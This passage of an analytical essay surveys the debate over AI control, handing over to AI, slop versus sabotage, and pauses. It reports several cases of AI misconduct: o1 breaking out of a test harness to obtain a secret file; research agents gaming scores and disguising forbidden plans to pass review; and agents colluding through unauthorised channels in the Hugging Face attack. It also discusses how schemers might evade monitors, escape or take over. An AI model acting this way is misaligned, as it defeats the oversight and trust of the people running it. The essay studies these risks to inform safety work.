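Clymer replied with a deliberately specific example in which developers train an AI to imitate Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Copies of that AI build and check an imitation that can do six months of work, which builds one that can do a year, and so on. Each step is small, so the main danger is that an imitation only pretends to be faithful. Yudkowsky answered that any AI able to imitate him successfully would already have become dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default, and said preventing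 it was most of the work left for human researchers.

(Another commenter thought the example would fail for a simpler reason. Some thinking has to happen in sequence, so a crowd of three-month workers can't generally replace one person who has six months. Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss.)

A developer can keep a model under control without knowing its motives, but shouldn't hand over to one without good evidence that it isn't scheming. One commenter asked what Clymer would do if he found that an early imitation was scheming, since training the behaviour away might only teach the model to hide it. Someone else suggested using the detector only to reject models. The developer would discard that model, train a new one by a different method and test again. This puts less pressure on models to fool the detector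 than training against it would, but it is slow, and a weak detector may eventually pass a scheming model.

A year after Clymer, Redwood Research returned to the subject in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which advises handing over only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires. Stronger ones are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, and AIs about as clever as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. The first AIs would only need to be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, and Redwood is fairly confident that this kind of self-improvement is possible.

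Redwood guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of only about a month over other developers. Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start, which requires AIs that aren't scheming and that do excellent work on questions where nobody can check the answers. Redwood says that handing over in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better.

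A company might also find that no model it can control is suitable for handover. Some of the work after handover involves subjects with very little data, so the AIs may have to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that could do this and also train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime might quickly become strongly superhuman. The first AI wise enough for handover could then be too capable to control, and the company would have to trust it without first being able to use it safely.

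### How much time is there?

In 2024, Redwood Research thought that the control window might last only six months or a year if a company developed stronger AI as fast as it could, and that this was reasonably likely to be too short. But it guessed that one to three years would pass between the leading developers reaching early transformative AI and others creating large risks of their own. If the leaders all kept their models under control and held off on uncontrollable ones, they might be able to use that time.

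Redwood's example of a lab with 30 years of research to do helps show whether this is enough. If the lab takes three months to set up and AI then speeds up its research 30-fold, it needs 15 months in total. AI 100 times faster still would shorten that by just under a year, but it is much more likely to be uncontrollable.

The example supports patience, but it also shows that the lab cannot finish at full speed. Fifteen months is longer than the six to twelve months that Redwood feared. The 30 years come to 360 months, so the speed-up the lab needs is 360 divided by the number of months left after the set-up:

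| Time available | Time left after set-up | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 360 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 120 times |
| 12 months | 9 months | 40 times |
| 15 months | 12 months | 30 times |
| 36 months | 33 months | about 11 times |

A slow, controllable AI is much less adequate when the window is short. A lab with three years could manage with AI weaker than Redwood assumed. A lab with six months would need AI four times as fast as in the example, which may mean using a more dangerous model or attempting less than the full 30 years of research. If ten years' worth were enough to make the next generation safe, a 30-fold speed-up would complete it in seven months, including the set-up.

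The time available now looks shorter than in 2024, at least without help from governments. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ties it to political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and determined action by the US government one to three. If only the leading company is willing to act, it can use whatever lead it has, which Greenblatt estimates at two to nine months. If hardly anyone at the company is willing to act, a small team inside it has to do what it can with limited computing power. The lead that Redwood hoped for in 2024 now corresponds to the plan in which the US government steps in.

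Measurements of the gap between developers are also not very reassuring. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by about four months. That is a useful warning about how quickly capabilities spread, but it is a poor measure of the lead Redwood had in mind, for several reasons:

- It compares open models with closed ones. The leading company's nearest rival may also keep its models closed and be only weeks behind.
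- It compares models that people outside the companies can test. A company with a much stronger model in internal use has a longer lead than the figure suggests.
- Matching a score is different from creating a large risk. A group that downloads a capable model may lack the computing power to run 100,000 copies of it or to train a successor.
- The gap could widen once AI does most of the research, because the leader would have the best AI researchers. It could also shrink if somebody stole the leader's model.

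If the real lead did turn out to be four months, the lab in the example would spend three of them on its set-up.

Greenblatt has since helped write a roadmap, set out in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company keeps building stronger models, under control, until it has one just capable enough for handover. Then it stops and spends most of its lead making that model trustworthy, because at that point its AIs can help most with safety research without being much too capable to control. It saves some of the lead for the AIs to use after the handover.

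A company with a larger lead could pause earlier as well. If its control measures were not going to last until the handover model, it might accept some risk of losing control before then to save time for later. According to the roadmap, this would probably reduce the total risk. This differs from the usual picture, in which a company stops at the limit of what it can control.

The roadmap is a rough draft and doesn't claim that the plan is safe. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan, and it expects real companies to behave less sensibly. It expects them to build stronger models too quickly and, because they want to keep people involved, to put off a deliberate handover until people are too slow to follow what is happening. The company would then have handed over by accident to whichever model it had at the time.

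### Making the window longer

A few months may well be too short, so one of the best uses of controlled AI is to gain more time. Redwood suggests that AI could help to measure risks in a way outsiders can understand, and to design restrictions that people would accept more easily, such as better ways of tracking computing power. The roadmap has more specific ideas, such as using AIs to look for secret AI projects, or to inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival is keeping to an agreement. Demonstrations of what AI can do might also persuade governments to give up more for a delay.

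The roadmap also discusses using AI to develop weapons that could threaten data centres, and it lists sabotage of competitors among the ways AIs might prevent a misaligned superintelligence after handover. It acknowledges that AI weapons research would be dangerous, partly because the AIs might take control of the weapons. Greenblatt's third route could therefore mean anything from a well-monitored treaty to one company or country forcing everyone else to stop. A treaty would need far more agreement, but force could start a war before the AI had caused any harm.

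A company could also stop developing stronger models, let its competitors overtake it, and devote all its resources to safety research that it gave away. The roadmap calls this "self immolation". Doing this would show governments that the company was serious, but the competitors might not use the research, and chief executives would be unlikely to agree. Copying human minds into computers looks even less practical on this schedule, because one very uncertain estimate in the roadmap is that it would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars.

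In 2026, some heads of AI companies began to publicly support slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a proposal to slow development, appeared in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

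The evaluators would help, because a company can't easily agree to slow down at a dangerous threshold if outsiders can't tell when the company reaches it. But they don't add time by themselves. The other two steps could, and they depend on competitors and governments. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, has no legal force and doesn't commit anyone to a slower pace. Six weeks later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for a doubled rate of progress. A company would be unwise to plan on more time than its own lead provides.

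### Should development stop before this stage?

MIRI thinks people should not take the gamble at all, and wants an international halt before AI becomes this dangerous. Its reasoning starts from a premise Redwood shares, that nobody can make superintelligent AI safe with current techniques. MIRI says many experts believe that, without a breakthrough, a rogue superintelligence would destroy every country, including the one that built it. If so, no country gains anything by winning the race, and each government has a selfish reason to want everyone to stop.

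MIRI also points out that current models often surprise the people who test them. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which it had to extract a secret file from another computer. The target failed to start because of a bug. The model found a flaw that gave it access to the program running the exercise, and restarted the target with instructions to hand over the file. It was doing what its testers had asked, so this isn't evidence of scheming. But it went through a part of the test system that they hadn't meant to expose, and a control scheme would have to close such routes before a scheming model found them.

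Supporters of control agree with much of this. Greenblatt, too, leaned towards restricting AI development immediately if that were viable. According to MIRI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voiced support for a coordinated halt. That support commits them to nothing until the other parties agree, and a company can express it sincerely while building its next model as fast as it can.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether a halt is achievable and when it should begin. Redwood would also like developers to hold off on strongly superhuman AI, perhaps for decades, but to begin the halt after they have early transformative AI to help them. In its example, that is the difference between 15 months of research and 30 years. A halt that started now would have to last until people had solved the problem largely by themselves, while computers got cheaper and cheating became easier.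 A later halt could use AI inspectors and much better evidence of the danger.

Waiting has a serious drawback, though. Developers would have to recognise the right moment and then stop when their models were more valuable than ever and their competitors were perhaps a few months behind. The roadmap itself predicts that companies won't stop at that point. If that is correct, a halt before early transformative AI may be politically difficult, but a halt just after it could be harder still, and using controlled AI first would have given up the easier opportunity. This is the strongest part of MIRI's case, and it doesn't depend on showing that control would fail on the first dangerous models.

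Preparing for control can still make sense for someone who agrees with MIRI about the halt, because the models that need controlling will arrive anyway if negotiations fail or take several years. No company can bring about an international agreement alone, but each can decide how carefully it runs its own models.

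## Does most of the danger come from later, stronger AI?

A company could run its first transformative models so carefully that none of them does any harm, and then build a stronger model that kills everyone. John Wentworth thinks nearly all the danger comes from these later models. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argues that early transformative AI is not very likely to kill people, and that when a company gets the stronger model wrong, scheming will probably not be the reason.

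Redwood Research accepts some of this, and Shlegeris has said that later systems may pose most of the risk. The two sides disagree about what will go wrong when people ask early AI to make later AI safe. Wentworth expects the AI to do bad research without meaning to, whereas Shlegeris thinks there is a serious chance it will do bad research on purpose.

### Death by slop

Wentworth begins with a deliberately simple two-stage model of AI development. Companies first build early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people. Later they build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. He thinks nobody has any idea how to solve them yet. As he understands it, advocates of control hope that early AI will solve these problems.

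In the disaster he considers most likely, AI companies keep behaving as they do today. A company notices that its new AI can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team puts the AI to work on superintelligence. The AI produces slop, but the team can't tell that the proposed solution is wrong, because it has only ever worked on the models of its own day and can't safely build a superintelligence to find out. The company adopts the solution and lets the AI improve itself, and if anyone ever discovers the mistake, it is too late to fix it.

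Nobody in this story lies, and the company could have run an excellent control evaluation that the AI passed honestly. In one of Wentworth's variants, somebody examines the AI with clever tools and concludes that it isn't scheming. Even if that conclusion is right, it doesn't help, because an AI that isn't scheming can still make mistakes in its research.

Some of the other variants involve people more than AI:

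- The company never asks its alignment team to work on superintelligence, or asks only so that it can look responsible.
- The team finds a good solution, but the company is large and hard to steer, and what it builds is a simplified version that doesn't work.
- The AI flatters the team with clever arguments that its favourite ideas will succeed.
- A researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal or to prove that it will work. The AI finds an argument that convinces this particular team and has a fatal gap in it, because such arguments are much easier to find than a real solution.

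One reader objected that a company's refusal to ask or listen is a leadership failure that no technical research can fix, and that the remaining failures would defeat any kind of safety research. Wentworth replied that technical understanding helps organisations too. Because people understand electrical engineering well, regulators can write sensible rules for it, managers can use its results, and mediocre engineers can work in it without fooling themselves. He accepted that several other kinds of safety research have the same weakness as control. His argument is therefore a complaint about much of the field, and he wrote about control because he was asked to.

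He does not think that researchers exaggerate the danger from early schemers. Many of them put the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, he says, because that is how likely they think it is that an early AI schemes successfully. He finds the range sensible for that event and thinks it leaves out most of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an early schemer causes a catastrophe and, if none does, a 60% chance that a later AI causes one:

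10% + (90% × 60%) = 64%

Perfect control of early AI would bring the total down to 60%, which is still terrible. But Wentworth's critics dispute the calculation's assumption that controlling early AI would leave that 60% unchanged.

### Why is bad alignment research hard to spot?

Slop is only dangerous when people can't recognise it, and how easily they can recognise it depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number, such as a model's test score, goes up. In normal science they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a theory fits the data, but new experiments and mathematics eventually settle many of the arguments. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the work. His examples include philosophy and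 forecasting the distant future, where experts have a poor record of agreeing.

Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science. He is fairly optimistic about automating it, because researchers can experiment on AI models quickly and look inside them. But he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to also require identifying dangers that no model has shown yet, judging plans for AI that doesn't exist, and deciding whether a set of experiments gives good reason to proceed.

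Mistakes are also more serious in alignment research. A company that trusts a bad idea for making its models more capable wastes a training run and tries something else, but it may not get another chance if it trusts a bad argument that a superintelligence is safe.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop this worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents study the next generation of agents and help people estimate the probability that it is scheming. They argue that the estimate could be compelling and catastrophically wrong even if every agent that worked on it was honest. People can't put the new generation in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then judge how much these reveal about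 how the new generation would behave in that position.

Human researchers make mistakes in such judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think that the mistakes of AI researchers will be harder to find, for several reasons:

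- Training rewards an agent for work that human judges approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that the judges don't notice.
- Agents make strange mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test under the name "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model taking it what the test was for.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.
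- Some arguments about superintelligence may be too difficult for people to follow at all.
- Agents with the same weights and training are likely to go wrong in the same way.

Shared mistakes can make an overall estimate badly wrong even when each study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a model that is in fact scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the signs, the chance that all ten miss is at least 10%. Adding a hundred more studies based on the same theory would not reduce the chance that they all miss below 10%.

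Slop and sabotage can both leave a company with a false result, but they call for different defences. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches innocent mistakes may miss a bug that the employee has hidden on purpose, so a company that suspects sabotage needs a stricter review. A schemer can also hold back good research, which a reviewer can't detect from the finished work alone.

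In another respect, slop is worse than sabotage. An AI that sabotages research may be able to produce the right answer, and a company that makes sabotage too risky might get it to do so. If the AI produces slop because it can't do any better, control measures could succeed completely, in the sense that the AI does its best, and the research would still be wrong.

### A chain of generations

There will probably be several generations of AI between the first transformative models and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks the problem stays hard even if each generation only has to deal with one slightly more capable than itself. The last generation before superintelligence has to work out how to align it. The generation before that has to make sure its successor really solves that problem, which is much harder than making sure its successor doesn't kill anyone. This requirement extends back through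 every earlier generation to the people who build the first transformative AI, who have to start a process that keeps producing correct research long after they can no longer check it.

If a chain has five steps and each has a 90% chance of going well, the whole chain has a 59% chance. If a company takes 20 smaller steps instead, each one needs a better than 97% chance of going well to match that 59%. Smaller steps therefore help only if making a step four times smaller cuts its chance of failure to about a quarter or less.

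The steps would not really be independent. An early mistake could spoil everything after it, for instance if one generation invents a flawed test and every later generation trains against it. A later, smarter generation might also find and correct the mistake, as scientists often do. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can count on this, because the company may have released a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. Their version of the plan also requires that the first agent in the chain not be scheming, and Redwood Research would say that a company won't know whether it is.

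### Shlegeris's reply

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but its conclusion did not persuade him. Stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed to him "quite robustly good" for reducing risk. He thought this was close to common sense, and that sceptics bore some burden of explaining why people should ignore AIs that were deliberately working against them.

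Part of his reason is that trouble at the first stage can make the second stage worse. For example, if a scheming AI escapes, its developer might feel forced to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that it would otherwise have put off. Preventing the escape would therefore lower the 60% in the calculation above as well as the 10%. Shlegeris did not say by how much. He admitted that he hadn't justified a numerical estimate in detail anywhere, partly because that would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI will go.

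He also said that control covers more than Wentworth thought. The agenda includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs, although control researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden, concentrated catastrophes because that problem is technically simpler. This answers the objection that control only stops early AI from killing people directly. If a schemer secretly sabotages the alignment research for its successor, and the successor then kills people, better control of the schemer might have prevented those deaths.

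It doesn't address the charge about slop. Shlegeris said in the same discussion that getting useful research from AIs that aren't scheming is not a control problem, though he was glad for people to work on it. So by his definition, Wentworth's main scenario is outside the scope of control.

Another reader worried that better ways of getting research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on alignment, so the gap between them would never close. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applied to anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage. He didn't think this made the worry wrong, but he still thought it was a good bet to develop methods that let people use AI more safely for the same benefit. The reader answered that the worry applied to most plans that don't include a pause, and Shlegeris said that control was not a complete plan and wasn't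 meant to be one. Someone else pointed out that stopping sabotage only speeds up the research that a schemer would have sabotaged. That could well be mostly safety research, because capabilities work more often has a clear score, which makes it harder to underperform unnoticed. But nobody in the discussion could show that schemers would prefer to sabotage safety research, and an AI might have its own reasons to fear a superintelligence that doesn't share its goals.

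### Does early AI have to solve superintelligence?

Greenblatt rejected a different part of the argument. He doesn't expect people to ask a controlled AI for a solution to superintelligence and then judge whether the solution is right. He finds it more promising to aim for trustworthy AIs that can replace everyone who works on safety but are not superintelligent. These AIs might later need breakthroughs of their own, but he doesn't think people need new research agendas to make such AIs substantially more likely to be well aligned, wise, and competent at open-ended work.

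If he is right, people have to get only the first link of the chain right. Carlsmith gives a reason to think this is the easier job. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build a safe AI researcher as good as the top human experts, so building the researcher can't be harder. He is cautiously optimistic that it mostly needs much more of the experimental work people already do. But Greenblatt's plan eventually requires people to stop checking the AI's research, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that they would.

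The commenter Greenblatt was answering partly agreed, writing that aiming below superintelligence made things much better. But the commenter added that some ways of establishing that much trust in an AI still involved large open research questions, and that the most reassuring methods seemed to leave the most questions open.

An AI that people consider trustworthy could still produce slop. It could be honest and well-meaning and pass every test for scheming, yet have a poor sense of when its own research is good enough. Handing over to it would then be the disaster Wentworth describes, with fewer people watching. Greenblatt includes competence and wisdom in his requirements, but control does nothing to provide them, and people would have to judge them using the kind of work that is hardest to check.

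### The argument they didn't have

About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth explained why he had never answered Shlegeris. He felt that Shlegeris had granted the limitations and then said that scheming seemed important anyway. Wentworth wrote that they had a real argument to have, because he expected scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite, but they had not had that argument. "We've identified a crux, and that's the state of things," he concluded, adding that not every debate is worth having.

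Wentworth outlined his reasoning in the comments. One participant said that he seemed to think it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against people, "which seems crazy to me". Wentworth said he was relying on several possibilities that were together more likely than the standard scheming story. The AIs that matter most might arrive before there are huge numbers of such geniuses. Basic methods, such as reading the models' reasoning, might still be enough to catch them. They might not scheme by default, or might fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another. The future might also be so strange that the whole picture is wrong.

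Reading a model's reasoning looks less likely to be enough when it matters than it did in January 2025, because OpenAI has since reported a substantial drop in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. There is still little evidence either way on whether models scheme by default.

Shlegeris and Wentworth also disagreed about what kind of wrong answer to expect. Shlegeris imagined an AI that occasionally lies when asked a question that would take a person eight hours to answer. He suggested asking it to justify the answer, then asking again in different words, because even von Neumann would have trouble inventing false explanations that always agreed. Wentworth thought this would catch the wrong kind of error. He expected the AI to make a natural mistake, such as one that most human experts also make, and to repeat it every time. Such an AI wouldn't have to invent anything to stay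 consistent, so its consistency would be little evidence that its answer was true. Wentworth conceded that this problem might not be very hard to fix, only harder than asking twice.

### How good is AI research when nobody can check the answer?

A reader asked Wentworth whether an AI that was solving famous puzzles in physics or biology would have shown that it could produce more than slop. He answered that he expected the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. When people can't check an answer properly, training rewards whatever appeals to their biases, so the AI gets better at appealing to them. This is a prediction about AI research in general, and by late 2026 there was some evidence to test it against.

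Mathematics is the most favourable case. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI models write convincing but false proofs, and a referee might accept one. However, the simple programs that check formal proofs will reject any false step, so they protect against both slop and sabotage. But nobody can yet express "this superintelligence is safe" in a form that such a program could check.

Progress on some alignment problems can be scored, which makes them the next best candidates for automated research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them and read one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half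 an hour of training on a single chip.

The scoring made it hard to improve one test at the expense of the others. For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. This multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

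The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents didn't know about. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that AI can do alignment research that isn't slop, at least when people have already decided what to measure. But when the agents trained against only one test, the results didn't generalise. The score went up without much real improvement, which is a small example of how slop arises.

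The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The people had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, some of which will have scored well by luck.

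In a smaller study, the same team came close to testing one link of Wentworth's chain. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker AI had done most of the measurable work of aligning the stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and people already knew which ten faults to look for. They also had a finished version for comparison, which a company aligning its first superintelligence would not have.

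Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. The cheating looks like ordinary gaming of a score, and it is weak evidence about sabotage because, as Chen and colleagues note, their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% figure would be very unreliable if copies of the model were scheming together.

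AI did much worse on research without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted away from the data a model learned from. The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

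They rejected both, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computers and searched the literature well, and the authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote papers about what didn't work. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated that study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

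Again there was no sign of sabotage. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and nobody found them hiding or misrepresenting results in the final papers. These honest attempts at research failed through poor judgement, which supports Wentworth's view that an AI can be unhelpful without scheming.

The two papers were not yet the dangerous kind of slop, though, because they didn't fool the reviewers. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. An alignment team in a hurry could easily do the same. The human reviewers had also spent months answering the same question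 themselves, an advantage the team wouldn't have.

Two papers can't settle much. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. The agents were not the strongest available, and newer models may do better. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is still striking, because the same model did very well when it had a score to improve and very badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

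### Using easy research to improve hard research

Carlsmith hopes that AI can help close this gap. If companies can automate the research that is easy to check, they can do an enormous amount of it, and use some of it to find out how far to trust AI on research that is harder to check. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the result to predict its performance on problems nobody can grade. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

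Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for alignment itself, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This closely resembles a control evaluation, so work on sabotage could produce better ways of catching slop. But someone has to know that the planted errors are errors, so the exercise can't include mistakes that every person and AI involved would make.

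These experiments also only work if the AI isn't trying to mislead the people running them. A schemer could do excellent work on problems that people can grade so that they trust it with problems they can't. A company needs some assurance that the AI isn't manipulating the results before it can measure slop this way. Control is therefore useful even in the disaster Wentworth describes, provided that early AI is reasonably likely to scheme. If Wentworth is right that early AI is unlikely to scheme, the experiments would work without control.

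## Could successful control make a later catastrophe more likely?

Control could do harm even if it works. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a March 2025 post, *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. He described the post as mostly a guess about how things will play out. He thinks control won't make much difference if companies are doing reasonably well at alignment. If they are failing, he thinks control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have frightened people into acting, without preventing a later catastrophe.

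### The dam

Kulveit assumes that the world is already hard to take over. For example, a rogue AI would have trouble overthrowing the Chinese government. He therefore expects that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, people and institutions outside the company would have stopped it without control a little later, after some damage that would have served as a warning shot.

In the comments, Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back the yearly, five-year and ten-year floods, but not the 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so when the big flood comes, it may destroy more than it would have without the dam. He also pointed to aviation, where governments and the international community acted only after accidents had killed people, even when the industry already knew about the underlying problems.

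Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from later AI is 30% if the public gets no serious warning and 20% if it gets one. Without control, the chance of a warning is 50%. With control, accidents are rarer and it falls to 20%. The later risk is then:

without control: (50% × 20%) + (50% × 30%) = 25%

with control: (20% × 20%) + (80% × 30%) = 28%

Control has raised the risk in the later stage by 3 percentage points. It would still be worth having if it lowered the risk from early models by more than about 3 points. The added risk would disappear if a company that caught its model in time could alarm people as much as an accident does.

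One commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit replied that he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots deliberately, but the commenter answered that Kulveit was still recommending that people not prevent them. His position would leave people who are already at risk unprotected because he expects protection to lead others to take more risks. This is a serious objection to withholding a safeguard that works. It matters less to a researcher deciding what to study, who has to leave some dangers to other people anyway.

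### What would people outside the company see?

Greenblatt called the problem "a live concern" but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misaligned AI were to avoid looking for it. He asked Kulveit which incidents would provoke a strong response from society, carry a low enough risk of takeover to be worth the warning, and also be prevented by control.

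The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage while trying to take over, with almost no chance of succeeding. He thought this unlikely, because an AI that wants power would usually do better to wait until its chances were good.

He expects a schemer to act mostly inside the company, where it might run an unmonitored copy of itself, sabotage research or manipulate staff. Outsiders would see none of this, so he thinks there would be no warning without control. He also thinks an escape is moderately likely to go unnoticed unless the company catches it. He said he would be much less excited about control if producing evidence were its only benefit.

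Kulveit distrusts arguments that depend on listing the ways an AI might misbehave. He expects a fairly smooth range of incidents, from small to very large, and thinks that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes when they secretly seek power. For instance, an AI might persuade a powerful user that safety rules are keeping it from being useful to him, and get him to help it escape. Without control, he expects that such attempts would come from less capable systems and that people could see afterwards what happened. He thinks the attempts that get past control measures would come from smarter and sneakier systems.

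His example of a useful early incident was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that unsettled users in 2023 and led some to call for its freedom. Greenblatt doubted that Sydney had motivated society much.

A commenter asked whether Kulveit would also favour letting anyone download AIs that could automate whole fields of research. That would produce plenty of public trouble and help outside researchers. But the commenter expected it to cause many deaths and make slowing down almost impossible just when people might want to.

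Some of the disagreement is about speed. Greenblatt said he may expect AI to advance faster than Kulveit does. If AI goes from clumsy to overwhelming in a few months, there won't be many medium-sized accidents to learn from, whether or not developers use control measures.

### What happens after a company catches its model?

Redwood Research counts catching a model scheming as a success because it thinks a shutdown then becomes far more likely. A cautious employee who could previously say only that the model might be scheming can now show colleagues what it tried to do. Greenblatt told Habryka in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* that catching an AI red-handed would be "pretty great".

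Kulveit argues that a safety team could learn of a near miss without the public finding out, since publishing the full details could destroy the company. He expects companies to put out vague statements instead, such as "our safety systems performed as designed, preventing bad things". He also doubts that a company would shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work. By then the staff may be having long conversations with the model about alignment, and it may have a good deal of influence over them. He therefore thinks the more important line of defence may be between the AI companies and everyone else.

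Habryka described what a company might do instead of shutting down. Its AI keeps trying to break out, so the company trains it to stop. The AI then grudgingly does a little work while still thinking about how to escape. To get more work out of it, the company trains it harder and ends up with "a really competent schemer".

Greenblatt accepted that such training can teach a model to hide better. He suggested training a separate monitor to report escape attempts, without at first training the model itself. He didn't expect constant attempts, and hoped that a company facing them would be reconsidering its choices. Redwood's premise therefore depends on the company responding sensibly. A company that follows Habryka's path could catch one model but make the next attempt harder to catch.

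### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these arguments because the safeguards failed but nobody died. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills without many of the protections it uses in its products. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack forced Hugging Face into an emergency response but did no major damage to the company's systems or customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

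OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed the first signs in late May: activity on an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the system the agents had been using, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The people leading the repair did not know that the agents had been talking to one another.

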